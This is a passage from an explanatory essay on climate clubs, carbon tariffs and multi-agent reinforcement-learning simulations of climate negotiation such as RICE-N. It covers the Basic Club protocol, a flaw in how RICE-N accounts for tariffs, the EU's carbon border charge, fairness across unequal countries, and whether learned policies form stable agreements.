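The European Union could aim its tariffs at the United States alone, but a country that retaliates by emitting more causes extra warming that harms every country, including the ones that kept their promises.

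## Climate clubs and tariffs as punishment

In 2015, Nordhaus proposed that countries form climate clubs and use tariffs against free-riders. Club members all commit to the same minimum effort on emissions, which he expressed as a carbon price, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, small tariffs were enough to sustain a large club that made deep emissions cuts.

The tariff works like a fine for not belonging. Unlike the Danish fine, it also hits countries that never promised anything.

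In the game with four identical countries, suppose a club requires a mitigation rate of 0.6. A country that stays out at 0.3 comes out ahead by 0.027, as in the two-country game, however many others have joined. Now suppose that each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.01:

| Members so far | Cost of their tariffs to an outsider | Gain from staying out | Outsider's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
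| 1 | 0.01 | 0.027 | stay out |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.027 | stay out |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.027 | join |

With these tariffs, if all four countries join, none wants to leave, and each gets a payoff of 0.604 instead of the 0.469 it gets without a deal. But no country wants to be the first, second or third member, so having no club is also stable, and the tariffs cannot get one started. If each tariff reduced an outsider's payoff by 0.03, a single member could bring in all the others.

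Each member collects the tariff at its own border, so the club needs no world government, but its members must be willing to punish. In Barrett's theory, countries are often unwilling to retaliate by cutting their own emissions less, because that hurts them as well. A large importer, by contrast, can gain from a tariff, because buying fewer foreign goods forces foreign sellers to lower their prices, and its treasury keeps the revenue. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) uses this in its analysis of clubs. The border taxes that are best for members are also the penalties that transfer the most welfare to them from free-riders. That makes the threat credible, at least until outsiders reply with tariffs of their own.

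### The rules of Basic Club

The Dutch team Below Sea Level turned this idea into a negotiation protocol for RICE-N, called Basic Club. Renting and colleagues describe four stages, which repeat every five years:

1. Each region proposes a mitigation level, from 0 to 9.
2. Each region accepts or rejects the proposals, and must then mitigate at least as much as the highest one it accepted. Regions with the same commitment form a club, so there can be several clubs at once.
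3. Members set their tariffs, within limits that depend on how much the exporting region mitigates.
4. The simulator runs the economy and the climate for five years.

Tariffs also have levels. A club at mitigation level 9 must charge a tariff of at least 3 on goods from a member of a level 7 club. A club at level 6 may charge a tariff of at most 2 on goods from a member of a level 8 club. In both examples, the limit is ten minus the exporter's mitigation level. A region can therefore lower the tariffs it faces by mitigating a little more, even if it stays well below the most ambitious club.

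The upper limit largely rules out retaliation, so Basic Club leaves out the risk of a trade war. In reality, an outsider can answer a club's tariff with an equally high one, and the members then have to weigh the cost of a trade war against the benefit of a larger club.

The rules also require members to punish by levying the tariff. Nordhaus had to explain why a country would want to do this, whereas in Basic Club the simulator removes the lower tariff levels from the member's choices.

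*Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (Dai, 2023) proposes a related protocol for RICE-N that starts from existing trade groups and resembles a customs union with a required mitigation rate. Such a club could be easier to start because its members already have trade benefits to lose.

### Did the tariffs reduce warming?

The Basic Club protocol lowered simulated warming from 4.43 degrees to 2.09, or to 3.20 when members could defect. Renting and colleagues presented these results in a brief for policymakers and estimated that extreme heat that used to occur about once a decade would occur 5.6 times a decade with the club and 9.4 times without it. They recommended that governments form clubs, charge outsiders a uniform tariff, and trade freely within their clubs and with more ambitious clubs.

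The team also tested other additions to the protocol. One abolished tariffs between members and on goods from regions that mitigated more. Another punished a single defection with maximum tariffs for the rest of the century. But the best results came from plain Basic Club and from the version that only added the option to defect. If tariffs were the reason regions complied, we might expect the rule with long-lasting maximum tariffs to outperform at least one of these.

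The mitigation commitments could have reduced warming without any help from tariffs. Basic Club uses the same highest-rate rule as the bilateral protocol, and an action mask enforces it. If untrained regions again choose levels at random and accept half of all proposals, the chance that a region accepts a top-level proposal from at least one of the 26 others is

1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74

This is lower than the 93 percent for paired offers because each region makes one proposal to everyone instead of 26 separate offers. It is still high enough for random choices to produce deep cuts at the start of training.

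In the policy brief, Renting and colleagues also warned about the tariffs. They wrote that RICE-N's sanctions did not affect rewards as expected, and that someone would have to correct this before testing whether clubs could survive the exit of their largest members. The evidence is in their separate critique of the simulator.

### Tariffs that hurt only the country imposing them

For the main test, Renting and colleagues used agents trained for 100,000 episodes without negotiation. In each run, they picked one region at random and assigned it to one of three groups. A "pariah" region faced a fixed tariff from every other region, a "free trade" region faced none, and a "control" region faced whatever tariffs the trained agents chose. The team tested pariah tariffs of 5, 7 and 9, with 1,000 runs for each group at each level. Some regions earn far more than others, so the team compared each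 region's reward with that region's usual reward.

The tariffs made no significant difference to the reward of the region they targeted. Renting and colleagues confirmed that the pariahs had faced higher tariffs.

The trained agents may have traded too little for tariffs to matter much, so the team ran a second test with fixed actions and a lot of trade, comparing maximum tariffs with none. Tariffs still had no effect on the rewards of the regions they targeted, but they reduced the imposing region's own reward by between 0.02 and 6.5 percent.

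The cause is in the way RICE-N calculates consumption. The simulator first works out how much one region ships to another, and subtracts that amount from what the exporter consumes at home. It then applies the tariff, which reduces only the amount the importer gets to consume. Suppose region B has 100 units of goods left after investment and ships 10 to region A, which imposes a 50 percent tariff:

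| | No tariff | 50 percent tariff |
|---|---|---|
| B ships to A | 10 | 10 |
| B keeps for itself | 90 | 90 |
| A consumes from B | 10 | 5 |

B's position is the same in both columns. The other 5 units disappear because the simulator calculates the tariff revenue but never gives it to anyone. In a real market, B would sell less to A or accept a lower price.

This reverses the incentives in Nordhaus's club, because the tariffs hurt the members that impose them and not the outsiders. Basic Club requires ambitious regions to put tariffs on all less ambitious ones, so the region with the highest commitment imposes the most tariffs and has the most to lose from them. Agents that learned from these tariffs would learn to avoid the most ambitious club.

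### Why less trade raised rewards

A tariff could still hurt B indirectly if A responded by importing less from it. Renting and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of trade, with tariffs at zero. Every region's reward was between 1 and 2,322 percent higher with no trade than with maximum trade, so a boycott would benefit its target.

The team suggests that this happens because RICE-N's regions prefer home goods, so imports do not make up for what they export. Under the consumption formula, a little trade can raise consumption while more trade lowers it. If home goods have a weight of 0.9, foreign goods have a weight of 0.1, and the exponent r is 0.5, ten home units alone count as 8.1. Swapping a tenth of a unit for foreign goods raises the total to about 8.2, but swapping a whole unit reduces it to 7.84.

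Comparing maximum trade with no trade could miss a benefit from small amounts of trade, so some regions might still lose if their partners cut them off completely. But a region could not rely on that threat, because reducing trade from a high level would at first make the other region better off.

Renting and colleagues conclude that RICE-N's "states have no leverage with which to negotiate". This means the tariffs cannot have caused the fall in warming from 4.43 to 2.09 degrees in their own simulations, since an agent can learn to avoid a tariff only if the tariff lowers its reward. The commitments to minimum mitigation levels, which the simulator enforced, are a much more likely cause.

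They propose two fixes. The first is to use the tariff revenue, for example to improve the importing government's finances and its capacity to import in the next step. The second is to charge the exporter for goods that the tariff prevents the importer from consuming. In the example above, B would lose the 5 missing units on top of the 10 it shipped, leaving it with 85 instead of 90.

RICE-N would need both repairs to reproduce Nordhaus's argument. Without the first, the tariff would hurt B but A would still lose 5 units, so a selfish region would have little reason to punish anyone. Without the second, A might gain from the tariff, but B would have no reason to avoid it.

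### The 2025 version of RICE-N

Zhang and colleagues presented the 2025 version at the machine learning conference ICML, with Basic Club and bilateral negotiation as its two protocols. Both protocols reduced warming with a small loss of production. Regions also shared the cost of cutting emissions more evenly under either protocol than in runs without negotiation.

Rawat specifies that under Basic Club, regions outside a club face a tariff proportional to the gap between their mitigation rate and the club's. A region that mitigates nothing would therefore face a higher tariff from a club with a higher mitigation rate. In the 2023 examples, the minimum tariff depended only on how much the exporter mitigated.

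Rawat also reports that a club with border tariffs was self-sustaining in the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. This result would be important if the tariffs gave regions a reason to stay, but much less so if they worked as they did in 2023, because a region could then leave without penalty.

Wozny and Acar helped expose the problem, so they had good reason to fix it, and joining the RICE-N team gave them the chance. Ecosyste.ms' *climate-cooperation-competition*, a page of statistics about RICE-N's public code, lists 55 pull requests (proposed code changes). An account named pjwozny, presumably Wozny's, made 21 of them, more than anyone else. Renting seems to have made four. The statistics do not show what any of these changes did.

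Neither the 2025 abstract nor Rawat's summary mentions a repair to the trade equations. Rawat describes the reward as utility from a mixture of home goods and imports "net of foreign tariffs". That could describe the old formula, in which a tariff reduces the imports a region can consume. But a short description could easily omit a penalty for the exporter, so the equations may still have been repaired.

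If the team repaired the equations, the new results are the first evidence from RICE-N that learning agents respond to the threat of a tariff. If not, the results provide little evidence about clubs in Nordhaus's sense. The lower temperatures would come from the mitigation commitments, as they probably did in 2023, and the tariffs would only make those commitments less attractive.

The main findings are consistent with the tariffs either working or not working. Bilateral negotiation also reduced warming considerably, and it involves no tariffs on regions that refuse to cut emissions. The more even sharing of costs doesn't require working tariffs either. Under a highest-rate rule, most regions can end up with similar commitments because each has accepted at least one demanding proposal.

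Rerunning Basic Club with tariffs set to zero and everything else unchanged could separate the two explanations. If warming stays the same, the tariffs have no effect on it. Repeating the pariah test in the new version would be easier, since it needs no further training.

The agents' design could also help a club form. According to Rawat, all regions share one neural network and differ only in the information it receives about them. When one region learns to accept a club's terms, the same change in the network makes other regions more likely to accept them, so each region does not have to learn this separately. Real governments do not learn this way, so even with working tariffs, the simulation could underestimate how hard it is to start a club.

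### The European Union's border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is the closest real-world equivalent to a climate tariff. It took full effect in January 2026, after a period when importers only had to report emissions. It covers a short list of goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. The charge depends on the carbon emitted in making the goods and on the difference between the European carbon price and the carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

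Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the European carbon price is €80 per tonne and the exporting country's is €10. The full charge to the importer is then 2 × €70, or €140. In 2026 importers owe only a small part of this, because the EU still gives its own producers of these goods most of their emission permits for free. The charge rises as the EU phases out the free permits, and reaches its full level in 2034.

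The EU designed the charge mainly to prevent carbon leakage, which happens when production moves from a region that prices carbon to places that don't, increasing emissions there. The Harvard-China Project's *Carbon-Pricing Clubs Could Cut Global Emissions* (2026) describes a club built on the same principle. Its members all price carbon and trade freely with one another, and their tariff on outsiders is just high enough to offset the carbon price's effect on production costs.

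A tariff of that size removes an outsider's competitive advantage but does not otherwise punish it. An exporting government can escape the charge by pricing carbon at home and collecting the money itself. But the incentive covers only the goods the country sells to Europe. If making those goods causes 3 percent of the country's emissions, the charge gives the government no direct reason to cut the other 97 percent. A steel company could also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its emissions.

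Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also find, in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, that border taxes based on carbon content do little to solve free-riding, while penalties that depend on club membership can achieve much larger emissions cuts. CBAM is therefore a poor guide to how well Nordhaus's club would work, even though CBAM inspired Basic Club.

A uniform tariff is also easier to administer because it avoids measuring the carbon in each product, which Renting and colleagues point out is expensive and open to fraud and lobbying. But it is harder to defend under WTO rules, which generally require a country to charge the same tariff on a product wherever it comes from. The rules allow exceptions for conserving exhaustible natural resources, but a tariff on every product, however little carbon is emitted in making it, seems harder to justify on that ground than a charge on steel.

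*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (Tarr, 2026) proposes a design intended to satisfy WTO rules. Members commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with goals every five years, and may use any measures the WTO permits. In trade with non-members, they charge high and rising import tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive goods, plus a uniform surcharge.

### How large could a club become?

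Recent economic models give quite different results, even though their tariffs work as intended. A club that requires more mitigation tends to attract fewer members. *Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) treats this as the central trade-off, between large cuts by a few countries and a lower carbon tax with many members. The designer has to choose the members, the tax and the tariff together. Once the tariffs in Basic Club work, a study could look for the same trade-off by fixing the club's mitigation level in advance and counting how many regions join at each level.

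Iverson (2024) divides the club into two tiers with different obligations. Countries in the second tier must set a carbon price equal to a fixed fraction of the average price in the first tier, or face tariffs. This gives the first tier a reason to do more, because each increase in its own price also raises the price in the second tier. In Iverson's model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the EU, which set a carbon price at 60 percent of the global damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

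The world then cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would if every country acted alone. That is only a third of the efficient cut, which implies that countries acting alone would achieve about 7 percent of the efficient cut. The scheme also depends on the United States and the EU being willing to lead.

Dutta and Mateen (2025), in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, formalize Nordhaus's proposal and find that at most three countries join a club that offers no payments, far fewer than in his own model. If members can pay individual outsiders, the club grows to half of all countries and every country is better off. If outsiders can make payments too, there is an equilibrium in which every country joins. Neither protocol that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 includes such payments, so a RICE-N region can offer only its own emission cuts to persuade a reluctant partner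 to join.

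## Identical countries and different countries

In the original two-country game, the best joint plan benefits both countries equally, so neither needs compensation. When the countries differ, the plan with the highest total payoff can leave one of them worse off than it would be without a deal.

### When the best joint plan hurts one country

Suppose warming harms country A twice as much as country B. In the payoff formula, β becomes 0.12 for A and 0.06 for B, instead of 0.09 for both, and mitigation costs stay the same. Acting alone, A now chooses a mitigation rate of 0.4 and B chooses 0.2. The best joint rate is still 0.6 for each, because a unit of mitigation still prevents 0.36 of damage across the two countries. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

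| | B chooses 0.2 | B chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 0.4 | 0.616, 0.820 | 0.712, 0.772 |
| A chooses 0.6 | 0.604, 0.844 | 0.700, 0.796 |

If both move to 0.6, the total rises from 1.436 to 1.496. A gains 0.084, but B loses 0.024, because it has to triple its mitigation rate for a cooler climate that it values much less than A does.

Retaliation cannot keep B in this deal, because B would prefer that both countries go back to their old rates. In the original game, a country that went back ended up worse off if its partner did the same. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) counts a game as a social dilemma only if every player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so by that definition this game is no longer one.

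A payment from A to B solves the problem if it is at least 0.024, so that B agrees, and at most 0.084, so that A agrees. With a payment of 0.05, A gets 0.650 and B gets 0.846. Such payments make the larger clubs possible in the model by Dutta and Mateen, but RICE-N and the Danish environment don't allow them. However, A has to pay because warming harms it more, even though it starts out with the lower payoff. If A were a poor country exposed to floods, it might be unable to pay, and many people would think it unfair to ask.

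Unequal cuts achieve nearly as much without any payment. If A cuts by 0.7 and B by 0.5, A gets 0.661 and B gets 0.829. Both do better than without a deal, and their total of 1.490 achieves 90 percent of the possible gain. A paired offer in RICE-N can represent this deal because the promised and requested rates may differ.

A club whose members all cut by the same rate cannot make B better off. The best common rate for B is 0.4, which gives it 0.808, less than the 0.820 it gets without a deal. A tariff could force B to join anyway, but B would then be worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

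When countries differ in costs, the best joint plan can instead leave the country with cheaper cuts worse off than no deal, as in Heitzig's three-country example. Suppose both countries suffer equally from warming (β = 0.09), but γ is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so A can cut emissions more cheaply. Under the best joint plan, A now cuts emissions by 0.9 and B by 0.3. A's payoff falls from about 0.71 without a deal to 0.69, while B's rises from about 0.73 to 0.80.

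### The ways in which country agents can differ

Damage and cost are only two of the possible differences. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into five kinds, each with a mathematical definition. Agents can differ in:

- what they observe
- how the rest of the world changes their own situation, for example how much a storm reduces a country's capital
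- how their actions change the world, for example how much of the world's emissions they control
- what earns them reward
- their policies, meaning how they act on a given observation

The first four are properties of the simulated world, and the last is a result of training. The climate simulators combine them in different ways:

| | RICE-N | Danish, four countries (2026) | Danish, ten countries (2025) |
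|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | differ | identical | differ |
| Damage from a given warming | same share of output | identical | differs up to 1,000-fold |
| Mitigation costs | differ | identical | differ |
| Discount factor | same | same | same |
| Observations | differ by region | same | same |
| Neural network | one for all regions | one per country | one per country |

All agents in each simulator also share a learning algorithm and a discount factor, so they can't differ in patience. Differences in patience could matter as much as differences in damage. Harm 50 years away counts about half as much at Nordhaus's discount rate as at Stern's. A country with Nordhaus's rate would therefore behave roughly as if warming did it half the harm, like B in the example above.

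The RICE-N column also omits the difference that caused the problem in that example, which is how much damage warming does to each region. Marjou and colleagues point out that every region has the same damage function, so warming reduces output by the same share everywhere. They recommend separate functions because regions respond differently to both global and local temperatures.

Agents can behave differently even if they are identical in the underlying game. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a swapping test to separate differences in behavior from differences in the game. Two agents have the same structural type if exchanging their roles, along with the matching actions, observations and states, also exchanges their rewards under every possible set of policies.

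The original two-country game passes this test. When A cuts by 0.3 and B by 0.6, they get 0.775 and 0.694, and swapping the rates swaps the payoffs. In the unequal game, the same rates give A 0.709 and B 0.760, but swapping them gives A 0.628 and B 0.841. The four Danish countries have identical costs, damages and emissions, so they are of one structural type, but they behaved very differently after training.

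### Identical countries, unequal effort

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues made the countries identical so that differences between them would not make the results harder to interpret. Equal effort is then a natural benchmark, and they interpret departures from it as strategy. They acknowledge that this choice leaves out the differences that dominate real negotiations, including those in income, damage and bargaining power. It also removes any reason for compensation, since an equal-effort plan that benefits one country benefits them all.

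An equal division would give each country 25 percent of the total mitigation effort. The learned policies often came nowhere near it. The ranges below cover four countries and three training runs:

| Damage | Fine for breaking an agreement | Share of total effort by one country |
|---|---|---|
| Low | none | 1 to 59 percent |
| Medium | none | 13 to 46 percent |
| High | none | 12 to 44 percent |
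| Medium | low | 19 to 33 percent |
| Medium | medium | 18 to 30 percent |
| Medium | high | 17 to 33 percent |

Unequal effort between identical countries is wasteful as well as unfair, because each further cut costs more than the last. In the original two-country game, mitigation rates of 0.9 and 0.3 prevent the same amount of warming as 0.6 and 0.6, but the total cost is 0.27 instead of 0.216.

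The countries could diverge because each had its own neural network. The networks normally start with different random weights, and each country tries different random actions during training. One country may find early on that less effort raises its reward, while another finds a useful kind of mitigation. Each then learns only from its own rewards, so nothing in training makes their policies similar again.

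The steep damage curve gives countries more reason to cut emissions when others cut less, which could widen such a gap, but the effect is small here. In the benchmark where a single country reduced its effort by about a third, peak warming rose from 1.512 to 1.524 degrees. Since the value of cutting emissions grows with the cube of warming, the other countries' incentive to cut rose by only about 2.4 percent.

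A simpler explanation is that a country lost little reward by doing the wrong amount of work. At low damage, the best and worst individual rewards in all three runs were less than 3 percent apart, even though one country did 59 percent of the work in its run and another did 1 percent. Mistakes that hardly affect the reward are difficult to correct through training. The countries' shares of the work also moved closer together at higher damage, where mistakes reduced rewards more. Some of the inequality that Moll-Elsborg and colleagues attribute to strategy may therefore be an artifact of training.

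### What a shared network changes

RICE-N uses one network for all of its regions, an approach called parameter sharing. This greatly reduces computation because the network learns from every region's experience at once. However, if two agents receive identical data, the network gives them identical probabilities for every action.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) shows how limiting this is with a two-player game. Each player picks one of two actions, and both earn a reward only if their choices differ. Two copies of one policy that always takes its most probable action always fail. If they choose at random, they succeed half the time, and standard training methods did no better.

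Patil and colleagues raised the success rate to 100 percent by giving each agent a new random number at every step. The agents see one another's numbers, which determine their ranks, and the network handles each agent according to its rank, so one can learn to lead and the other to adjust. The ranking was essential, since replacing it with unstructured noise in a separate combat game reduced the win rate to zero.

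The four Danish countries all observe the same thing, so if they had shared one network with no input identifying the country, they would have had the same policy and could not have settled into lasting roles as a hard worker and a free-rider. The resulting equality would not have been evidence of cooperation. In the two-country game, two copies of one policy would still tend towards 0.3, because at 0.6 each copy earns more when it happens to cut slightly less.

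Sharing a network also has a drawback when agents differ, because the network applies what it learns from one region to others where it does not fit. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how different the agents are during training and let only similar ones share a network. In a climate simulation, this could save computation without assuming that a small oil exporter and a large importer should learn from the same experience.

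### Ten invented countries

The earlier Danish experiment by Lassen and colleagues had ten countries with very different coefficients. Here are five of them, with the cost of a year of full effort on each kind of mitigation:

| Country | Share of world emissions | Sensitivity to warming | Energy | Methane | Farming and land use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 percent | 50 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
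| 4 | 5 percent | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 2 percent | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 14 percent | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 9 | 10 percent | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After more than a million training steps, the countries had specialised. Some made close to the maximum effort on methane, others kept up a moderate effort on energy, and a few relied heavily on farming and land use. Specialising makes sense with these costs, since three of the ten countries pay 0.01 or less for a year of full effort on land use, while four others pay 10 or more.

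The 2025 environment had no negotiation, so the countries did not agree to specialise. Each country can find its own cheapest kind of mitigation without considering the others. Lassen and colleagues also gave no best joint plan for comparison, so the specialisation does not show whether the countries cut emissions as much as they should have.

The coefficients suggest that some of them had good reason not to. Country 8 suffers 71 percent of the total damage, while country 5 suffers less than 1 percent. A year of full effort on methane by country 5 lowers world methane emissions by about 0.08 percent. Methane has caused roughly 0.5 degrees of warming so far, so the reduction eventually prevents about 0.0004 degrees. At 1.5 degrees of warming, that reduces damage over 40 years by about 0.65 for country 8 but only about 0.006 for country 5, far less than the 0.1 country 5 would lose by making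 the effort.

Country 8 would therefore gain several times what the effort costs, and could easily afford to pay country 5 for it. Adding Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' negotiation stages to this scenario would let country 8 offer extra cuts in return, but not money. Those cuts would be a weak incentive because country 5 would benefit little from less warming.

Lassen and colleagues designed these countries to make learning difficult, not to resemble real ones. A thousandfold difference in sensitivity probably exaggerates the importance of transfers, whereas making countries identical hides it.

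### Who pays for mitigation in RICE-N

Renting and colleagues looked for patterns in who bears the cost of mitigation under their club protocol. They ran the version with an option to defect 40 times and calculated how closely each region's mitigation cost was correlated with its other characteristics:

| Characteristic | Correlation with mitigation cost |
|---|---|
| Carbon intensity (emissions per unit of production) | 0.94 |
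| Level of technology | −0.40 |
| Output | −0.25 |
| Capital | −0.26 |

Regions with dirty production paid much more, and regions with little technology or capital paid somewhat more. Renting and colleagues conclude that a club needs to come with technology transfer and wealth redistribution, neither of which RICE-N can represent.

The strongest correlation is largely built into the model. RICE-N, like DICE, makes the cost coefficient b proportional to carbon intensity, so a region that emits twice as much per dollar pays twice the share of output for the same mitigation rate. We should expect a correlation near 1 if the protocol pushes most regions to similar rates.

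Renting and colleagues report the other correlations as statistically significant, but the 40 runs all use the same 27 regions, so there are only 27 independent cases. With that few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.38 in either direction to pass the usual significance test. The correlation for technology barely passes, and those for capital and output do not. The simulated regions also don't correspond directly to real countries, so the results are weak evidence about which real countries a club would burden most.

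Marjou and colleagues tested differences more directly by changing one region at a time. They varied the long-run population and technology growth of a high-reward region, a middle one and a low-reward one by up to 10 percent. On average across these variations, negotiation reduced the high-reward region's reward by 4 percent, the middle one's by 14 percent and the low-reward one's by 5 percent. None of the three changed rank, and no single region had much effect on the collective result.

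We can learn little from this about how differences affect bargaining, because the changes were tiny compared with the differences already in the model. The top region earns about 37 times as much reward as the bottom one. The team kept the changes small because the simulator could not handle large disruptions, such as a sudden fall in population. The uneven losses are more informative. Marjou and colleagues note that a protocol under which one region loses 14 percent and another loses 4 percent could cause conflict between them, even if their ranking stays the same.

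### Equal treatment and fair treatment

Inequity aversion, a common method for making learning agents cooperate, reduces an agent's reward when it earns less or more than others. This can discourage free-riding among identical agents, because a gap in their rewards often means that someone is free-riding. Agents that differ from one another may earn unequal rewards even when none of them is free-riding.

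Demir and colleagues tested this in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. Five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving. Under a related method that also aims for equal rewards, they attacked the high earners with a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps. The attacks narrowed the gap in rewards, so the method encouraged them.

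A climate simulation would face the same problem. In Marjou and colleagues' runs without negotiation, the poorest region earned a reward of 0.7, while the other 26 averaged about 6.3. A penalty equal to a tenth of that gap would cancel most of the poorest region's reward, regardless of how much anyone mitigated.

Demir and colleagues instead measure how well each agent does within its own range, from 0 for its worst result so far to 1 for its best. In their example, one of two prisoners gets five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If both cooperate, their sentences are one year and six years, but both score 0.67. Demir and colleagues also give agents with more influence a stronger incentive to consider others. With these changes, and a version of the method that needs only local information, both kinds of agent cooperated more in Harvest and the targeted attacks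 stopped.

This is a useful way to detect free-riding but a narrow idea of fairness. A poor country that reaches 0.67 of its range gets the same score as a rich country that does, so the method doesn't count the original inequality between them as unfair. Governments disagree about whether it is unfair when they argue over who should pay for past emissions.

Adding up rewards also involves a judgement about fairness. In RICE-N, the richest region supplies about 14 percent of the collective reward and the poorest about 0.4 percent. Halving the poorest region's reward would therefore lower the total by only about 0.2 percent.

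*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) compares two ways of weighting countries in such a sum. A utilitarian sum counts everyone's welfare equally, so an extra dollar adds more if it goes to someone poor. Negishi weights, which many regional climate models use, give rich countries more weight so that redistributing income doesn't raise the sum. The utilitarian approach can lead to more or less mitigation than Negishi weights do. It leads to more if poor countries suffer relatively high damage from each extra tonne of emissions and their mitigation costs rise steeply.

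The weights can matter a lot in the unequal two-country game. If A's payoff counts double, A cuts by 0.5 and B by 1 under the best plan, and the combined rate rises from 1.2 to 1.5. B's payoff falls to 0.64, below the 0.820 it gets with no deal. If B's payoff counts double instead, the combined rate stays at 1.2, but A makes two-thirds of the cuts.

Biswas and colleagues used their JUSTICE framework to measure how equally 12 regions shared emissions under different policies. The Gini index they used is 0 when all regions emit the same amount and approaches 1 when a single region emits everything. A policy that balanced temperature and economic output had the lowest average inequality, while policies that favoured either goal were less equal. The climate policy may have required developing countries to limit emissions they needed for growth, and the economic policy probably let rich, high-emitting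 countries emit more.

Equal emissions are not necessarily fair, however. This version of the index counts every region once, whatever its population. If a region of 100 million people emits as much as a region of a billion, the index scores them as equal, although the smaller region emits ten times as much per person. The index also doesn't measure who pays for the cuts or who suffers the damage. Biswas and colleagues themselves call for separate measures of equity based on regional damages and costs.

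JUSTICE also gives all 12 regions the same reward, based on global temperature and global output. A region whose own economy shrinks loses no reward if the world as a whole does better, so it never needs compensation and has no reason to free-ride. The compromise policy may be more equal than the alternatives, but the experiment cannot show whether a self-interested government would accept it.

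## Whether the learned behaviour is a stable agreement

Papers on simulated climate negotiations use the word "cooperation" for at least four different results:

- less warming than without negotiation
- a higher total reward for all the agents together
- commitments that the agents keep
- an equilibrium that every agent prefers to having no deal

A treaty economist would call only the last of these a stable agreement. The other three can each occur alone.

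Suppose both countries in the original two-country game promise a mitigation rate of 1 but manage only 0.95. Their emissions fall to 0.1, from 1.4 without a deal. But each country gets a payoff of 0.711 instead of 0.721, both have broken their promises, and either would gain by cutting emissions less.

The total reward can rise without any change in warming. When warming harms country A twice as much as country B, A cuts emissions by 0.4 and B by 0.2 if each acts alone. If both happen to cut by 0.3 instead, warming is the same but mitigation costs less overall, so the total reward rises from 1.436 to 1.442. This can happen without the countries promising anything, and it leaves B worse off by 0.015.

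Countries can also keep every promise without changing their behaviour, for example if each promises a cut of 0.1 and then makes the cut of 0.3 it would have made anyway.

If every agent prefers an equilibrium to no deal, the total reward is higher in that equilibrium. But agents can reach it without making promises or cutting emissions. For example, two countries may keep their tariffs low only because each expects the other to retaliate if it raises them. Both are better off than in a trade war, but their emissions may be no lower.

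The published results differ in which of the four they achieve:

| Experiment | Less warming | Higher total reward | Commitments kept | Stable and better for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICE-N, paired offers (Marjou and colleagues) | yes | no | yes, the mask allows nothing else | no, as no region gained |
| Danish, low fine | yes | yes | mostly | better for all, stability untested |
| Danish, medium fine | yes | yes | yes | better for all, stability untested |
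| Danish, high fine | yes | unclear | yes, but countries promised little | no, as one country did worse |

The Danish entries compare each fine with agreements that carried no fine. Without a fine, the best reward any country got in any run was −21.94. With the low fine, the worst was about −21.64, even after subtracting what the country paid in fines, and with the medium fine it was −21.92. Every country therefore did better under the low or medium fine than any country did without one. This is the strongest evidence in Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' results that agreements can benefit everyone, but it does not show whether a country could have done better still by changing its own policy.

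### Why learning may not end in an equilibrium

Proofs that a reinforcement learner will find a good policy usually assume that its environment follows fixed rules, which is not true when the other agents are learning too. Heitzig and colleagues point out that even very simple learners can then keep repeating the same cycle of actions. In a game of Chicken, for example, each country wants to cut emissions only if the other does not. If neither cuts, both respond by cutting. Each then sees the other cutting and stops, and the cycle starts again. The learners never reach either of the game's two equilibria, in each of which only one country cuts.

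A2C and PPO change their policies gradually, which dampens such swings but does not guarantee that they die out. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* finds that when agents learn from noisy information, their behaviour does not converge in general. Even in strongly monotone games, a well-behaved class with a single equilibrium, the agents may move away from that equilibrium infinitely often. The plain two-country game belongs to this class, so a policy that researchers save at the end of training may come from a period when the agents were away from the equilibrium.

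Negotiation adds a further difficulty because it creates many equilibria. Under conditional commitments, one equilibrium of the two-country game has A cutting by 0.55 and B by 0.65, each on condition that the average is at least 0.6. A gets 0.765 and B gets 0.729. Another equilibrium reverses the roles. If each country learns its part in the equilibrium that favours it, both offer 0.55 on condition that the average is at least 0.6. Each policy would be sensible if the other country offered 0.65, but the average is only 0.55, so both commitments lapse and each country gets 0.721.

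Heitzig and colleagues also blame the way the competition's algorithm represents choices. Because it learns a separate probability for each level of mitigation, it cannot move gradually from a rate of 0.5 to 0.6. It has to shift probability from one level to another, possibly one far away. Random choices also lower payoffs when mitigation costs rise steeply. If two countries each choose 0.3 half the time and 0.9 half the time, they average 0.6, but the randomness leaves each with only 0.721, the same as with no deal. Heitzig and colleagues recommend a version of A2C that works with continuous actions.

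Moll-Elsborg and colleagues avoid some of this problem by testing greedy policies. However, the agents learned while their partners were still choosing partly at random, so the greedy policies might not form an equilibrium even if the partly random ones had reached one in training.

### What the learners did in a solved game

In the two-country game, the learners trained by Heitzig and colleagues reached a joint payoff of about 1.47, roughly halfway between the payoff without a deal (1.442) and the best possible payoff (1.496).

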